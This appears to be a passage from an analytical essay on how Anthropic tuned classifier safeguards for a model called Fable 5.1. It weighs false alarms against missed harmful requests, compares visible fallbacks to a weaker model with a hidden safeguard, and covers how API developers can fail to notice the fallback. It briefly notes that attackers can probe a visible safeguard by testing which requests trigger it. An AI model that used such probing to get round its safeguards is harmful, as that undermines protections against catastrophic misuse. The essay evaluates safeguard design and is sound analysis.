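Suppose the old classifier flagged 10,000 requests, ten of them from people planning harm, and the new one flags 1,500. Flags fall by 85% whether the new classifier still catches all ten or only five. If it catches five, it releases one harmful request for about every 1,700 harmless ones. That might be a good trade for mild insults but not for help with a biological weapon.

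In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Blocking such a request would now be a false alarm, though it was correct under the old policy, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

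In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5, and that the new model's greater hacking ability justified a wider safety margin.

### Why Anthropic accepted the false alarms

Anthropic mainly argues that misuse in a field like biology could be catastrophic, so preventing even one rare case could outweigh a very large number of worse answers. It also argues that harmful and beneficial requests are hard to tell apart. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. An attacker can disguise a dangerous task as this kind of research.

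The same weighting of rare, severe harms decided whether the clinical-note corrector was worth using, but here nobody knows the numbers. The weight depends on how likely an attacker is to succeed with Fable 5's help and fail with Opus 4.8's. Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 could help an attacker significantly, but they can't measure how many people would try.

The company also argues that waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, a biologist loses little when a request falls back to Opus 4.8, because that was the best generally available Claude model before the launch and Fable 5 can still help with everything outside the blocked areas. But each fallback gives the biologist a worse answer than Fable 5 would have given without safeguards.

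A delay is the fairer comparison for the launch. That comparison becomes less relevant as time passes, because Anthropic could have finished a better classifier by then. The August update took about two months, roughly the delay the company had described.

Anthropic has a financial reason to narrow its safeguards further than would be best for the public, because it loses customers through false alarms, while most of the damage from a missed attack would fall on other people. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions. Without published miss rates, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has narrowed the safeguards too far.

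### Visible and silent intervention

Users can report only the changes they can see. Within about a day of the launch, they had filed many bug reports about harmless messages that triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic says such reports help it narrow the safeguards. Users could not have filed similar reports about the hidden safeguard, because its false alarms would have looked like ordinary mistakes by the model. They also could not check the estimate that it affected 0.03% of traffic.

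A visible fallback also tells users that a weaker model wrote the answer, so they can check it more carefully, rephrase the question or use another service. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the request or send it to the weaker model. In that case, the user does part of what an acceptance rule usually does.

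However, Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by trying different requests and seeing which ones trigger it, so it has to be robust. The company said an invisible one could be "targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives. Making a safeguard visible may therefore cause more false alarms while making each one less harmful.

For most users, that is probably a good trade. A visible false alarm leaves them with the weaker of two good models, whereas a hidden one could lead them to use deliberately weakened advice. Secrecy is easier to justify when attackers are skilled and persistent, and when harmless users almost never ask similar questions. Chip design and model training don't fit that description well, since many companies and universities do both.

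A fallback that is visible to some of the people it affects can be hidden from others. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how this can happen to developers who use the API. If the classifier blocks a streamed answer before any text appears, the weaker model's answer starts with no marker in the stream. Later messages in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model, also without a marker. Only the usage record, which lists the model behind each attempt, reliably shows the switch.

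A developer who logs only the model they requested will attribute Opus's answers to Fable 5. The developer's customers may not know which model answered unless the app shows it. If a customer who doesn't know complains about a poor answer, the complaint will probably reach Anthropic as a fault in the model, if it gets there at all.

Users who see a notice still don't know what Fable 5 would have answered. To measure the damage from false alarms, Anthropic could take a random sample of flagged requests that reviewers judge harmless, generate answers from both models, and have people compare them blind. The same method would work for a hidden safeguard, where it matters more because there are no complaints to learn from.
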